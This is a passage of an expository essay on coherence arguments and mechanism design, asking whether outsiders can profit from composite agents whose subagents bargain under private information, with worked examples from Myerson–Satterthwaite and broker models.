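# Whether inefficient internal bargaining makes a composite agent exploitable from outside

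## What it means to exploit an agent made of parts

A composite agent is a system that people treat as one agent although its choices result from the interaction of several parts, called subagents. Firms, households, committees and markets are the usual examples, and some theories of the mind describe a single person the same way. Each subagent has its own preferences and, usually, information that the others lack. Economists who work on mechanism design, the study of what rules can achieve among people with private information, have proved that subagents must sometimes leave mutually beneficial deals undone. According to coherence arguments, which come from decision theory and are common in writing on AI safety, an agent that wastes value in this way can be exploited, or will change until it behaves like a single consistent maximizer. Together, the two claims suggest that outsiders should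 be able to profit from composite agents all the time, but whether they can depends a good deal on what "exploit" means.

Suppose a firm has two divisions, a workshop and a laboratory. The workshop has a machine that is worth either $0 or $80 to it and either $20 or $100 to the laboratory. Each manager knows only their own division's value, thinks the other division's two possible values are equally likely, and wants the best result for their own division. Under the firm's rule, both managers declare a value and, if the laboratory's is higher, it buys the machine at the price halfway between them. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, analysed a seller and a buyer with these numbers and showed why such a rule fails. A workshop manager whose machine is worth $0 expects $30 from declaring honestly, since the price will be $10 or $50 with equal chance. Declaring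 $80 brings $90 half the time and nothing otherwise, which is $45 on average.

Suppose the machine is worth $0 to the workshop and $20 to the laboratory. The workshop's manager declares $80 and the laboratory's manager declares $20, so there is no sale and the machine stands idle, though any price between $0 and $20 would have suited both. Can an outsider now make money from the firm?

A subagent's type is what it privately knows about itself, which here is the machine's value to one division. The result is Pareto-dominated because some alternative, such as a sale at $10, is better for at least one subagent and worse for none. A procedure is incentive-compatible if each subagent does best by reporting its type honestly when the others do, and the halfway rule is not incentive-compatible.

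### The coherence argument

An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives each outcome a number, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the option with the highest total. In an example from Yudkowsky (2017), *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, someone values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. A coin toss that pays one orange on heads and three plums on tails is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 to that person, who should therefore trade an apple for it.

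Why expect any agent to choose like this? The classical answer is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, restates for mathematicians. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it assumes four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly, and independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them alone. If all four hold, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery *L* to lottery *M* exactly when

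$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)u(\omega).$$

"Coherent" sometimes means less than this. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive.

The coherence argument adds a claim about losses and a claim about capable agents:

1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy: another available strategy would do better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
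2. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will come to maximize expected utility.

The theorem does not establish the first premise by itself, because it involves no trades or losses. The premise needs a separate argument that breaking each axiom causes the agent some loss. This is easy to show for transitivity but much harder for completeness, which is the axiom that composite agents tend to break.

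On the second premise, Levine appeals to selection. An agent that pays to trade its way around a cycle ends up poorer, so competition may over time favour agents that look like maximizers even if nobody designed them that way. Yudkowsky concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that humans might be unable to see a very capable machine's remaining lapses, in which case they should still model it as coherent. This matters for exploitation because an outsider cannot deliberately exploit an inconsistency it cannot find.

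### Three kinds of loss and profit

The standard picture of exploitation is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts but that leaves it worse off by its own standards while an outsider profits. Yudkowsky imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays one cent to change it for pineapple, then switches for free to onion and again to mushroom, ending up with the original slice and one cent less.

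The firm, by contrast, has a forgone gain, which is a benefit it could have had but did not take. The gain is $20, the difference between what the machine is worth in the laboratory and in the workshop. Both managers are where they started, and nobody has taken anything from them. A forgone gain is a loss only in comparison with what might have been, and it exists whether or not anyone else collects it.

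Now suppose the stranger buys the machine from the workshop for $5 and sells it to the laboratory for $15. The stranger keeps $10, and each division is $5 better off. The $10 is an intermediary's profit, which an outsider earns by arranging a deal that leaves no subagent worse off. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) refer to this sort of profit in *Why Not Subagents?* when they observe that a third party could charge for arranging contracts among subagents. They use it to challenge economists who deny that a market behaves like one big utility maximizer. If it doesn't, they argue, someone should be able to make money by writing the contracts that would make it one.

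Writers on coherence often use "exploitable" for all of these. This causes little confusion with a single agent, but whether a composite agent counts as exploitable can depend on which meaning is used. Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing.

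Suppose the same trades are split between two departments of a firm. One department has 8 apples, and the first trade exchanges them for 2 oranges, which its head prefers. The other has 2 oranges, and the remaining two trades exchange them for 5 apples, which its head prefers. The outsider again gains three apples, which looks like a money pump if we consider only the firm's totals. Yet both heads prefer what they have now to what they had before, so by their preferences the outsider has made an intermediary's profit. The departments missed a better bargain, since they could have swapped the 8 apples for the 2 oranges between themselves, and the outsider kept the difference. "Worse off by its own standards" has no fixed meaning for a composite agent until someone specifies whose standards count, and here only the subagents have preferences.

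### Two standards of efficiency

John Wentworth and Nate Soares, two AI alignment researchers, disagreed about whether a market of utility maximizers is itself a utility maximizer. Their disagreement stemmed from the distinction between losing resources and missing out on gains. The weaker standard of efficiency requires only that nobody can pump resources out of a system, while the stronger one also requires that the system never pass up a guaranteed gain.

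In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) had argued that we should expect real systems to meet the weaker standard, which does not produce a utility function. His example is a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only by unanimous vote. One member wants pepperoni whatever else is on the pizza, and the other wants mushrooms. The committee keeps whichever topping it has, because the first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom and the second vetoes the reverse. Nobody can lead such a committee round in a circle, because every change it accepts is at least as good for each member. Wentworth showed that a unanimous committee can represent any preferences without cycles. He proposed financial markets as the main real example, since they are hard to exploit but their behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. On his account, selection pressure removes systems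 that others can drain, but it would not obviously remove a system that just keeps what it has.

Refusing to trade in either direction is different from being indifferent, and this difference is why no utility function can represent the committee's preferences. Suppose both members prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one ranks anchovy above both and the other ranks it below both. The committee then has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom and pepperoni would each have the same utility as anchovy and so the same as each other, which contradicts the members' shared preference for pepperoni over mushroom.

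Soares replied that such a committee can miss changes that both members want. Wentworth and Lorell report that this reply changed Wentworth's mind. The committee will refuse to switch from mushroom to anchovy because one member objects, and from anchovy to pepperoni because the other does, even though the two switches together would take it from mushroom to pepperoni, which both members want. The members can therefore gain, on suitable terms, by agreeing in advance that each will give up a veto. Every such agreement fills a gap in the committee's preferences. Once no such gaps remain, the options fall into groups, the committee ranks each group above or below every other, and a group's rank serves as its utility.

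A committee that refuses every offer loses nothing, so requiring it to avoid being pumped gives it no reason to complete its preferences. Only requiring it to take sure gains pushes it to complete them, and so towards a single utility function. But to complete them, the subagents have to strike a bargain. Wentworth and Lorell allow that the system could still end up with dominated preferences if there is "some kind of bargaining breakdown", though they treat this as a residual possibility. Bargaining did break down in the firm with the idle machine, even though each manager was acting sensibly.

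### What the subagents could have done

Economists judge a bargain against two benchmarks. The first-best is the outcome the subagents would reach if everyone knew all the types. In the firm, the machine would then go to the laboratory unless it is worth $80 to the workshop and $20 to the laboratory. The average gain across the four equally likely combinations of types would be $35. The second-best is the best outcome any procedure can reach when types are private and no type of any subagent may expect to lose by taking part, a condition called the participation constraint.

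Myerson worked out the second-best procedure for these numbers. A mediator takes a confidential report from each side. If the reports are $0 and $100, the machine is sold for $50. If they are $0 and $20, it is sold with probability 5/6 at a price of $20, and if they are $80 and $100, with probability 5/6 at a price of $80. A workshop manager with a $0 machine now expects $33.33 whether he reports honestly or claims $80, so he gains nothing by lying. However, a mutually beneficial sale fails one time in twelve overall, which lowers the average gain from $35 to $33.33. No other rule would do better. By the revelation principle, any equilibrium of any procedure, even one in which people lie, can be matched by an incentive-compatible procedure with the same results, so it is enough to search among the honest ones. The example is related to the impossibility theorem that Myerson had proved with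 Mark Satterthwaite in 1983.

Suppose the firm adopts this procedure, the true figures are again $0 and $20, and the one-in-six chance comes up, so the machine stands idle as before. With hindsight, the outcome is as bad as it was under the halfway rule, since a sale at $10 would still have pleased both managers. But this time they had no better procedure to use. If a rule always moved the machine when the reports were $0 and $20, and also when they were $80 and $100, claiming $80 would become profitable again, so the procedure must sometimes leave the machine idle to keep the reports honest.

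Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, built this distinction into a general scheme. They compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when the subagents' welfare is measured and whether the incentive to lie is taken into account. They also found that the members of a group may unanimously reject a decision rule that is efficient given those incentives. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, describes arguments that agents who settle on a procedure before they learn their types can reach an incentive-efficient result, whereas agents who already know their types may face further restrictions.

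The coherence argument now depends on what "available" means in its first premise. If it covers any outcome that someone who knew everything could identify, the firm follows a dominated strategy whenever the machine stands idle. If it covers only procedures that the managers could actually run, a firm at its second-best does not follow a dominated strategy, even though its machine will sometimes stand idle. The second reading seems better for an argument about selection, because competition can favour a rival only if the rival does better, and a rival whose managers keep the same secrets from each other cannot. A rival with a single manager who knows both figures can do better, so a defender of the coherence argument may fairly reply that this is how composite agents will eventually give way to unified ones. But that is a claim about removing the private information, and it needs its own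 defence.

The stranger's offer could also hurt the divisions. The economist Richard Zeckhauser argues that, in bargains over several issues at once, a chance to renegotiate inefficient results afterwards would make matters worse, because it removes the outcomes that keep people honest. Outside help could have a similar effect. If the workshop's manager expects a stranger to rescue every failed sale, claiming $80 becomes attractive again, so an intermediary who leaves both divisions better off today may lower what they can expect on average.

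Whether a stranger can make money from the firm depends mostly on three things: what the stranger knows, whose consent the trade needs, and where the subagents end up compared with where they began. The same is true of a market, a household or a team of AI agents. A stranger who has not learned that the figures are $0 and $20 will hear the same claim of $80 that the laboratory heard, so there is no reason to expect the stranger to do better. If a committee must agree unanimously, its members can refuse any change that hurts one of them, but a firm in which either manager may sign alone has no such protection.

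## A buyer and a seller inside one agent

The firm with the idle machine is close to the smallest possible composite agent. It has two subagents who must agree on a price for one object. Economists have worked out exactly how well such a pair can do without help, so we can check whether an outsider could do better and keep some of the difference. We assume the outsider knows only what each manager knows about the other, which is the values the other might place on the machine and the probability of each.

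### The best rule for the machine

Myerson calls a trader weak if the trader would accept a wide range of prices and strong otherwise. The workshop's manager is weak if the machine is worth $0 to him and strong if it is worth $80. The laboratory's manager is weak if the machine is worth $100 to her and strong if it is worth $20. Under the halfway rule, a weak workshop manager has an incentive to claim to be strong if he expects the laboratory's manager to be honest.

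The laboratory's manager faces the same temptation, so the result depends on how each manager expects the other to behave. Myerson finds three equilibria. In one, the workshop's manager always claims $80 and the laboratory's manager is honest, because a price of $90 still leaves her $10 when the machine is worth $100 to her. Sales then yield $30 on average, compared with the first-best of $35. In the second, the roles are reversed and the average yield is the same. In the third, each weak manager claims to be strong with probability 0.6, and the average falls to $20.

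Suppose instead that both managers report in confidence to a mediator. Two weak managers always trade, at $50, and two strong ones never trade. If exactly one is weak, they trade with probability *q*, at a price that gives the weak manager a gain of *y* dollars and the strong one 20 − *y*. *y* cannot exceed 20, because a strong manager would then expect to lose by taking part.

A weak workshop manager who reports honestly expects ½*qy* + 25. If he claims $80, he sells only to a weak counterpart, with probability *q* and at a price of 100 − *y*, so he expects ½*q*(100 − *y*). Honesty is at least as good as lying if

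$$q \;\leq\; \frac{25}{50-y}.$$

The limit on *q* rises with *y*, so the best choice is *y* = 20, which allows *q* = 25/30 = 5/6. This is the second-best procedure, with its average gain of $33.33.

The derivation covers only rules that treat the two managers alike. To rule out a lopsided rule that does better, Myerson sets up a linear programme with eight variables, but adding up how much more weak managers must expect in order to report honestly gives the same answer. A weak workshop manager who claims $80 gets whatever a strong one gets, plus $80 each time the machine sells, because the machine is worth nothing to him. If every beneficial sale took place, a manager who claimed $80 would sell half the time, so a weak manager would have to expect at least $40 more than a strong one to report honestly. The same is true of the laboratory manager. Each manager is weak half the time, so these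 extra amounts would average at least $40 in total, while the sales would bring in an average of only $35.

Let *a* be the chance of a sale when only the laboratory's manager is weak, and *b* the chance when only the workshop's manager is. Keeping both managers honest costs 20(*a* + *b*) dollars on average, and the sales bring in 25 + 5(*a* + *b*). The sales cover that cost only if *a* + *b* is at most 5/3, so the average gain can't exceed $33.33, however the managers divide it.

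The managers must report separately for this procedure to work, because a workshop manager who had already heard the laboratory manager admit to $100 would claim $80 and expect 5/6 × $80 = $66.67 instead of $50. The mediator must also be willing to leave the machine idle after learning that both managers would gain from a sale. Eilat and Pauzner (2021) point out that a benevolent intermediary cannot credibly promise to act against the parties' interests in this way, though a separate institution or a hard-wired device could. A firm with a benevolent mediator would therefore fall short of its second-best.

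### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Bargaining can be efficient when each side has only a few possible values. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives the example of a seller whose value is 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is 0 or 3. If they trade at a fixed price of 2 whenever both agree, every beneficial trade happens and neither side can gain by lying.

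Their theorem covers a seller who owns one indivisible object and faces one buyer, where each trader's value for the object varies continuously. The two values are independent, each has a positive probability density throughout some interval, and the intervals overlap, so either trader might value the object more. Both are risk-neutral. Neither can prove their value to the other, an assumption made explicit in lecture notes from Ohio State University. Under these conditions, no procedure can at once be incentive-compatible, satisfy the participation constraint, work without outside money and always give the object to whoever values it more.

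In the proof, the seller's value *s* lies between *s*₀ and *s*₁, with distribution function *F* and density *f*. The buyer's value *b* lies between *b*₀ and *b*₁, with distribution function *G* and density *g*. A procedure transfers the object to the buyer with probability *p*(*s*, *b*). By the revelation principle, we need only consider procedures in which reporting values honestly is an equilibrium.

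A seller who reports a value slightly above the true one gets what the higher type gets, plus the difference in value each time the object sells. Honesty must be at least as good as this, and the higher type must not gain by reporting the lower value. Together, these requirements mean that as *s* rises, the seller's expected gain *U*ₛ falls at a rate equal to the chance of a sale. A seller's expected gain is therefore that of the least eager type, *s*₁, plus the chance of a sale added up over the types from *s* to *s*₁. The buyer's gain *U*ᵦ builds up from the least eager buyer, *b*₀, in the same way.

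Without outside money, the two traders' average gains must add up to what their trades produce, which is the average of (*b* − *s*)*p*(*s*, *b*). Substituting the expressions for the gains and rearranging gives the equation in Myerson and Satterthwaite's Theorem 1:

$$U_S(s_1)+U_B(b_0)=\iint\left[\left(b-\frac{1-G(b)}{g(b)}\right)-\left(s+\frac{F(s)}{f(s)}\right)\right]p(s,b)\,f(s)\,g(b)\,ds\,db.$$

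The two fractions account for what types must receive to report honestly. If a reluctant type trades more often, more eager types could do better by imitating it, so they must get more as well. By the theorem's converse, if more eager types trade at least as often as less eager ones and the right-hand side is not negative, some set of payments makes the procedure incentive-compatible, acceptable to every type and self-financing.

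Finally, insert the efficient rule, under which the object changes hands exactly when *b* exceeds *s*. The equation reduces to

$$U_S(s_1)+U_B(b_0)=-\int_{b_0}^{s_1}\bigl(1-G(t)\bigr)F(t)\,dt,$$

which is negative when the intervals overlap. At least one of the two least eager types therefore expects to lose and would refuse to take part. The integral is also the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible.

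If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the condition in Theorem 1 requires the buyer's value to exceed the seller's by at least 1/2 on average among the trades that take place. Under efficient trade, the average difference is only 1/3. If the buyer and seller trade only when the difference is at least *d*, the average difference is (1 + 2*d*)/3, which reaches 1/2 at *d* = 1/4. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that trading at differences of 1/4 or more is the second-best. The average gain over all pairs of values is then 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with 1/6, or about 0.167, for the first-best.

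The subsidy needed for efficiency is also 1/6, so a benefactor would have to pay the traders as much as all their trades are worth to raise the gain from trade by about 0.026.

The halfway rule does much better here than it did with the machine. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for two-thirds of its true value plus 1/4 and the buyer offers two-thirds of its true value plus 1/12. Neither is honest, but the object sells exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which is the second-best outcome. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the rule alone how much a composite agent wastes.

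### How ownership changes the problem

The participation constraint depends on what each subagent keeps if it refuses to trade, and therefore on who owns what. Suppose the laboratory starts with the machine. Transferring it is then beneficial only if the machine is worth $80 to the workshop and $20 to the laboratory. As Myerson observes, a mediator can propose a price of $50, which both will accept only in that case. The firm no longer loses anything, even though the private information is unchanged.

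Efficient trade is also possible when ownership is shared. In an example from the Ohio State notes, two people each own half of an object, and their values for it are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Whoever reports the higher value buys the other half for a third of that reported value. This rule is efficient, incentive-compatible and acceptable to every type. Neither person knows when reporting whether they will buy or sell, so the temptation to understate the value as a buyer offsets the temptation to overstate it as a seller.

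Real subagents usually bargain over more than one thing. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study two agents and two different assets. Each agent privately knows how much it values each asset alone and the two together. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of its parts and substitutes if it is worth less. Whether any procedure can be efficient, self-financing and acceptable to every type depends on the combination of who owns the assets and whether they are complements or substitutes.

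| | One agent owns both assets | Each agent owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible for some distributions |
| Substitutes | Possible for some distributions | Impossible |

Complements with divided ownership are the easiest case to picture. Suppose the workshop owns a press and the laboratory owns a die. Each is worth at most $10 by itself, but the pair is worth at least $100 to whichever division has both. Either division can then offer far more for the missing piece than its owner could get from keeping it, which leaves plenty to fund the payments needed to make both divisions report their values honestly. If one division owns both pieces, the only question is which division should have the pair, and the original impossibility result applies again.

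The positive result for substitutes is less robust. It depends on cases where owning both assets is worse than owning one, as may happen with patents that carry maintenance fees. Figueroa and Skreta note that the result disappears if an owner can discard an unwanted asset for free. The pattern also changes if the assets are identical and a single number describes each agent's type. Efficiency is then impossible whenever one agent owns both assets, but it can be possible under divided ownership, even for substitutes.

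So a composite agent does not always leave gains untaken when its parts have private information. If it does leave some, we still need to know whether an outsider can collect them.

### An outsider who knows only the odds

If a buyer and a seller run their second-best procedure, no outsider can replace it with one that gives the outsider a positive expected profit *π* and lets every type of each trader expect to do at least as well as before. This holds even if the outsider can collect reports, set different prices for the two sides, use lotteries or offer a menu of contracts.

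By the revelation principle, we can assume that both traders report honestly to the outsider. Let *r*(*s*) be what a seller of type *s* expects to receive and *t*(*b*) what a buyer of type *b* expects to pay. If the averages of these over all types are *R* and *T*, then *π* = *T* − *R*. Now remove the outsider, keep the same rule for moving the object, and have the buyer pay the seller directly the amount

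$$x(s,b)=r(s)+t(b)-T+\frac{\pi}{2}.$$

A seller of type *s* does not know *b*, but *t*(*b*) averages out to *T*, so this seller expects to receive *r*(*s*) + *π*/2. A buyer of type *b* expects to pay *R* + *t*(*b*) − *T* + *π*/2, which equals *t*(*b*) − *π*/2. Each trader therefore expects to be better off by *π*/2 than under the outsider's procedure. This gain does not depend on what they report, so each still does best by reporting honestly. Every payment goes from one trader to the other.

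The traders would then have a self-financing procedure that every type prefers to the second-best. No such procedure exists, because the second-best already has the highest average gain of any self-financing procedure. So the outsider cannot expect a profit.

Theorem 1 leads to the same conclusion. When Myerson and Satterthwaite bring in a third party, they add that party's expected profit to the gains of the least eager types on the left-hand side of the equation. If none of these gains is negative and the profit is positive, the right-hand side must be positive. By the converse part of the theorem, the buyer and seller could then have followed the outsider's rule for transferring the object without a subsidy. Börgers and Norman (2005), in *A Note on Budget Balance under Interim Participation Constraints*, prove more generally that when types are independent, a budget that balances on average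 can achieve the same results as one that balances in every case.

To earn $1 on average from the firm and leave its managers as well off as before, an outsider would need sales worth $34.33. That would mean completing about 93 percent of the sales in which exactly one manager is weak. Keeping the managers honest would then cost $37.33, so the outsider would lose money.

The argument does not depend on the composite agent having chosen the procedure with the highest average gain. In the second-best procedure, strong managers gain nothing, and they might insist on something better. Myerson describes two alternatives that also keep *q* at its limit:

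| Weak manager's gain *y* from a strong one | Chance of a sale if exactly one is weak | A weak manager expects | A strong manager expects | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5/6 | $33.33 | $0 | $33.33 |
| $10 | 5/8 | $28.13 | $3.13 | $31.25 |
| $0 | 1/2 | $25 | $5 | $30 |

All three are interim incentive-efficient, a concept from Holmstrom and Myerson. "Interim" means the stage when each subagent knows its own type but not the others'. A procedure is efficient in this sense if no other incentive-compatible procedure is better for every type of every subagent. An outsider's profit would contradict this kind of efficiency as well, because *π*/2 would go to every type.

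A firm that uses the procedure in the bottom row gives up $5 of a possible $35 on average and misses one beneficial sale in every four rounds. An uninformed outsider still cannot collect any of that money without leaving some type worse off. Switching to the procedure in the top row would add $3.33, but each strong manager would lose $5.

A firm with a poorly chosen procedure has no such protection. Under the halfway rule, in the equilibrium where weak managers lie with probability 0.6, a weak manager expects $18 and a strong one expects $2. An outsider could sell them the procedure in the middle row for a flat fee of $1 each. After the fee, weak managers would expect about $27.13 and strong ones about $2.13, so everyone would gain. The outsider would earn $2 a round without learning either manager's type. That $2 is an intermediary's profit, which the managers could have kept by adopting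 the better procedure themselves.

### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that the types are independent. Suppose instead that the machine tends to be valuable to both divisions or to neither, perhaps because both depend on the same orders. The chance that it is worth $100 to the laboratory is 60 percent if it is worth $80 to the workshop, and 40 percent if it is worth $0 to the workshop. An outsider could then attach a bet to the workshop's report of $80 that pays its manager $40 if the laboratory reports $100 and costs him $60 if it reports $20. A manager who truthfully reports $80 breaks even on the bet, on average. One who reports $80 when the machine is worth $0 to him expects to lose $20 on it. Under the halfway rule with these odds, lying would otherwise gain him only $10, so he will be honest. With a matching bet for the laboratory, every beneficial sale goes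 through.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean established the general result, which economists call full surplus extraction, in the 1980s. If each agent's type carries information about the others' types, an uninformed designer can bring about the efficient outcome while leaving every type with no more than it would get by refusing. If a firm is at its second-best outcome, such a designer could give each type what it already expects and keep the rest of the surplus.

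The managers cannot easily copy the scheme by betting against each other, because whoever takes the other side of a bet has a reason to misreport to win it. Kosenok and Severinov (2008) explain this problem in *Individually rational, budget-balanced mechanisms and allocation of surplus*. They find that with two agents, no probability distribution guarantees efficiency without outside money for all possible preferences. With three or more agents, almost every distribution does, apart from some small cases. A pair of subagents may therefore need an outsider to take the other side of their bets, while a larger group can usually manage without one.

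In *Correlated Information and Mechanism Design*, McAfee and Reny (1992) call the gains from private information an artefact of assuming independence. They also find conditions under which two bargainers with correlated values can trade efficiently. But the bets grow as the correlation weakens, and a manager with a limited budget may be unable to pay. The no-profit result is therefore most convincing when the correlation is weak or the subagents cannot afford large losses.

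Risk neutrality matters for a similar reason. Handing back the profit leaves every type better off on average, but it can make individual payments more variable, and a buyer may even have to pay without getting the object. Risk-averse subagents might not want this. They might also pay an outsider to bear some of their risk, giving the outsider a profit from insurance. But the inefficiency itself may vanish. Garratt and Pycia (2015) show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade is generally possible if the value of money can depend on the trader's circumstances and preferences do not respond too strongly to private information. In a later version, they add that enough risk aversion also makes it possible, and that realistic levels can suffice.

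The proof also assumes that the second-best procedure is still available if someone refuses the outsider's offer. But a refusal may reveal information. If the laboratory's manager took the workshop's refusal as a sign of weakness, she would expect $66.67 from claiming $20 and only $50 from honesty, so the second-best procedure would stop working. The workshop's manager might then accept a bad offer to avoid sending that signal. Crawford attributes the further restrictions on informed agents to information leaking this way while they bargain over which procedure to use. Holmstrom and Myerson call a decision rule durable if it can withstand a unanimous vote to replace it.

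Finally, the managers must know about the outsider when they report. The stranger who offers $5 for the machine and resells it for $15 after a failed sale doesn't need to know the managers' types, because both managers will agree only if the true values are $0 and $20. But the offers must come as a surprise. If the managers expect them whenever the second-best procedure fails, a weak workshop manager expects to make $36.25 by claiming $80 and only $33.75 by reporting honestly, so the procedure breaks down.

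An outsider has a more lasting opportunity if he arrives before the managers know their own types. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier work had found efficient, self-financing procedures that leave some types expecting a loss. In the firm, such a procedure could give each manager $37.50 when weak and −$2.50 when strong. A manager who already knows he is strong would refuse it, but one who does not yet know his type would accept, because it gives him $17.50 on average and the second-best gives him only $16.67. An outsider could charge the two managers up to $1.67 in total for drawing up this contract, if they had not thought of it themselves.

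### A broker who controls the only channel

Some subagents cannot deal with each other directly, perhaps because of regulation, secrecy or lack of time. Myerson and Satterthwaite ask what a broker would do if a buyer and a seller could trade only through the broker. The broker still does not know their types, but now the only alternative to the broker's offer is no trade.

A profit-seeking broker arranges a trade when the first bracketed term in the equation of Theorem 1 is at least as large as the second. For values uniform between 0 and 1, this means 2*b* − 1 must be at least 2*s*, so the buyer's value *b* must exceed the seller's value *s* by at least 1/2. The broker pays the seller *b* − 1/2 and charges the buyer *s* + 1/2. If the seller's value is 0.2 and the buyer's is 0.9, the broker pays 0.4, charges 0.7 and keeps 0.3, and each trader gains 0.2. Accepting smaller differences would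 bring more sales, but the broker would have to offer eager traders better terms too, which would cost more than the extra sales bring in.

The average results for the uniform case follow by integration:

| | Smallest difference at which they trade | Total gain | Traders keep | Broker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broker with sole control | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
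| Second-best without a broker | 1/4 | 9/64 | 9/64 | 0 |

If the traders had no way to trade directly, the broker earns an intermediary's profit of 1/24, or about 0.042, and the traders together gain the same amount. No type of buyer or seller is worse off than with no trade.

The comparison changes if the traders could have run the second-best procedure. Together they get less than a third as much through the broker as that procedure would have given them. A seller who places no value on the object expects 1/8 through the broker and 9/32 without, and no type of either trader does better with the broker. If the two had a working channel and the broker closed it, they would lose about 0.099 on average, more than twice what the broker earns. The broker's profit would come from controlling the channel, not from the inefficiency of the traders' own bargaining.

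In the firm with the machine, a broker with sole control would offer the workshop $0 and ask the laboratory for $100. The deal would go through only if both managers were weak. The broker would earn $25 on average, and the managers would keep nothing.

*Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi et al., 2024) proves that a profit-maximizing broker preserves at least half the first-best gain whenever the buyer's and seller's values are both uniform, even over different ranges. For other distributions, the share can be arbitrarily close to zero, even if both values have the same distribution. The construction behind this second result starts from a buyer who values the object above any amount *x* with a probability proportional to 1/*x*. Doubling the price to such a buyer halves the chance of a sale, so expected revenue stays the same. Since each sale also means paying the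 seller, the broker always prefers a higher price and fewer sales.

A broker with less information can do less damage. Hajiaghayi and colleagues consider a broker who knows only one past value from each side and offers the higher as a price to the buyer and the lower as a price to the seller. If the two sides' values have the same distribution, at least a twelfth of the first-best gain remains on average, whatever that distribution is.

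## An outsider who learns what the subagents hid

An outsider who knows only the odds cannot profit from a buyer and a seller who are already at their second-best. But an outsider may learn what the two sides hid, because mediators keep records, managers talk, and a careful observer can sometimes estimate a division's costs. The value of this information depends on whether the outsider gets it before or after the managers bargain.

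### Knowing the types beforehand

Suppose an outsider knows what the machine is worth to each division and offers the managers a contract before they report to the mediator. If both managers are weak, the machine changes hands for $50. If only the workshop's manager is weak, the outsider buys the machine for $16.67 and sells it for $20. If only the laboratory's manager is weak, he buys it for $80 and sells it for $83.33. If both are strong, nothing happens.

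A weak manager expects ½ × $50 + ½ × $16.67 = $33.33 from this contract and a strong one expects nothing, the same as under the second-best procedure. But under the contract every beneficial sale goes through, so the average gain rises from $33.33 to $35, and the outsider keeps the extra $1.67.

As long as the managers can fall back on their own procedure, the outsider can get at most $1.67 on average, because no contract can produce more than $35 on average and the managers will not accept less than $33.33 between them. When both values are uniform between 0 and 1, the same subtraction gives 1/6 − 9/64 = 5/192, or about 0.026.

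The managers would be unwise to let the outsider apply this contract unchecked. When both are weak, he could tell each of them that the other is strong, buy the machine for $16.67 and sell it for $83.33. Zhang (2017), in *Resolving Informational Inefficiencies In Bilateral Trade*, shows how to remove the temptation by rearranging the payments so that the broker earns the same amount whatever he announces. In the firm, the outsider would take a flat $1.67 each round and the payments would be as follows:

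| Machine's value to workshop and laboratory | Machine moves? | Workshop receives | Laboratory pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $100 | Yes | $61.67 | $63.33 |
| $0 and $20 | Yes | $5.00 | $6.67 |
| $80 and $100 | Yes | $68.33 | $70.00 |
| $80 and $20 | No | $11.67 | $13.33 |

Each type still expects what it expected before, although a strong manager now loses money in some rounds and makes it back in others.

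The $1.67 that the outsider takes from the firm each round is an intermediary's profit, although it could look like exploitation from the firm's accounts alone. He earns it by supplying knowledge that the managers could not credibly give each other. No type of either manager expects to lose, and the firm had no procedure of its own that would have earned the money. The firm has more reason to complain if he got the knowledge by reading its files, since a better lock would have kept it from him, but the lock would not have earned the firm the $1.67.

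The outsider can do more damage by selling the same knowledge to one side. Suppose both managers are weak, and he privately tells the workshop's manager so. The workshop's manager then claims $80 and expects $66.67 instead of $50, so he would pay up to $16.67 for the tip. The laboratory's manager, who reports honestly and doesn't know about the tip, expects $16.67 instead of $50. Both managers are weak in a quarter of all rounds, so the outsider can earn up to $4.17 a round on average from tips, two and a half times what he could make by arranging sales. The laboratory loses an average of $8.33 a round. The outsider can collect up to half of this, and the other half is lost to everyone because some sales that would have gone through now fail.

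Here the outsider profits at a subagent's expense because he needs only one manager's consent. An informed outsider who wanted to maximize his profit would therefore rather sell secrets than repair the firm's bargaining.

### Brokers who know something

If the managers have no procedure to fall back on, an outsider who knows what the object is worth to each of them can take the whole gain from trade. He buys it at the seller's value and sells it at the buyer's. In the firm, he would earn $35 a round instead of $1.67.

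It might seem that the traders should always want their broker to know as little as possible. Zhang finds that this is wrong. In one of his examples, the values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the broker knows only whether each value lies in the bottom, middle or top third of that range. That is enough to make every beneficial trade happen without outside money:

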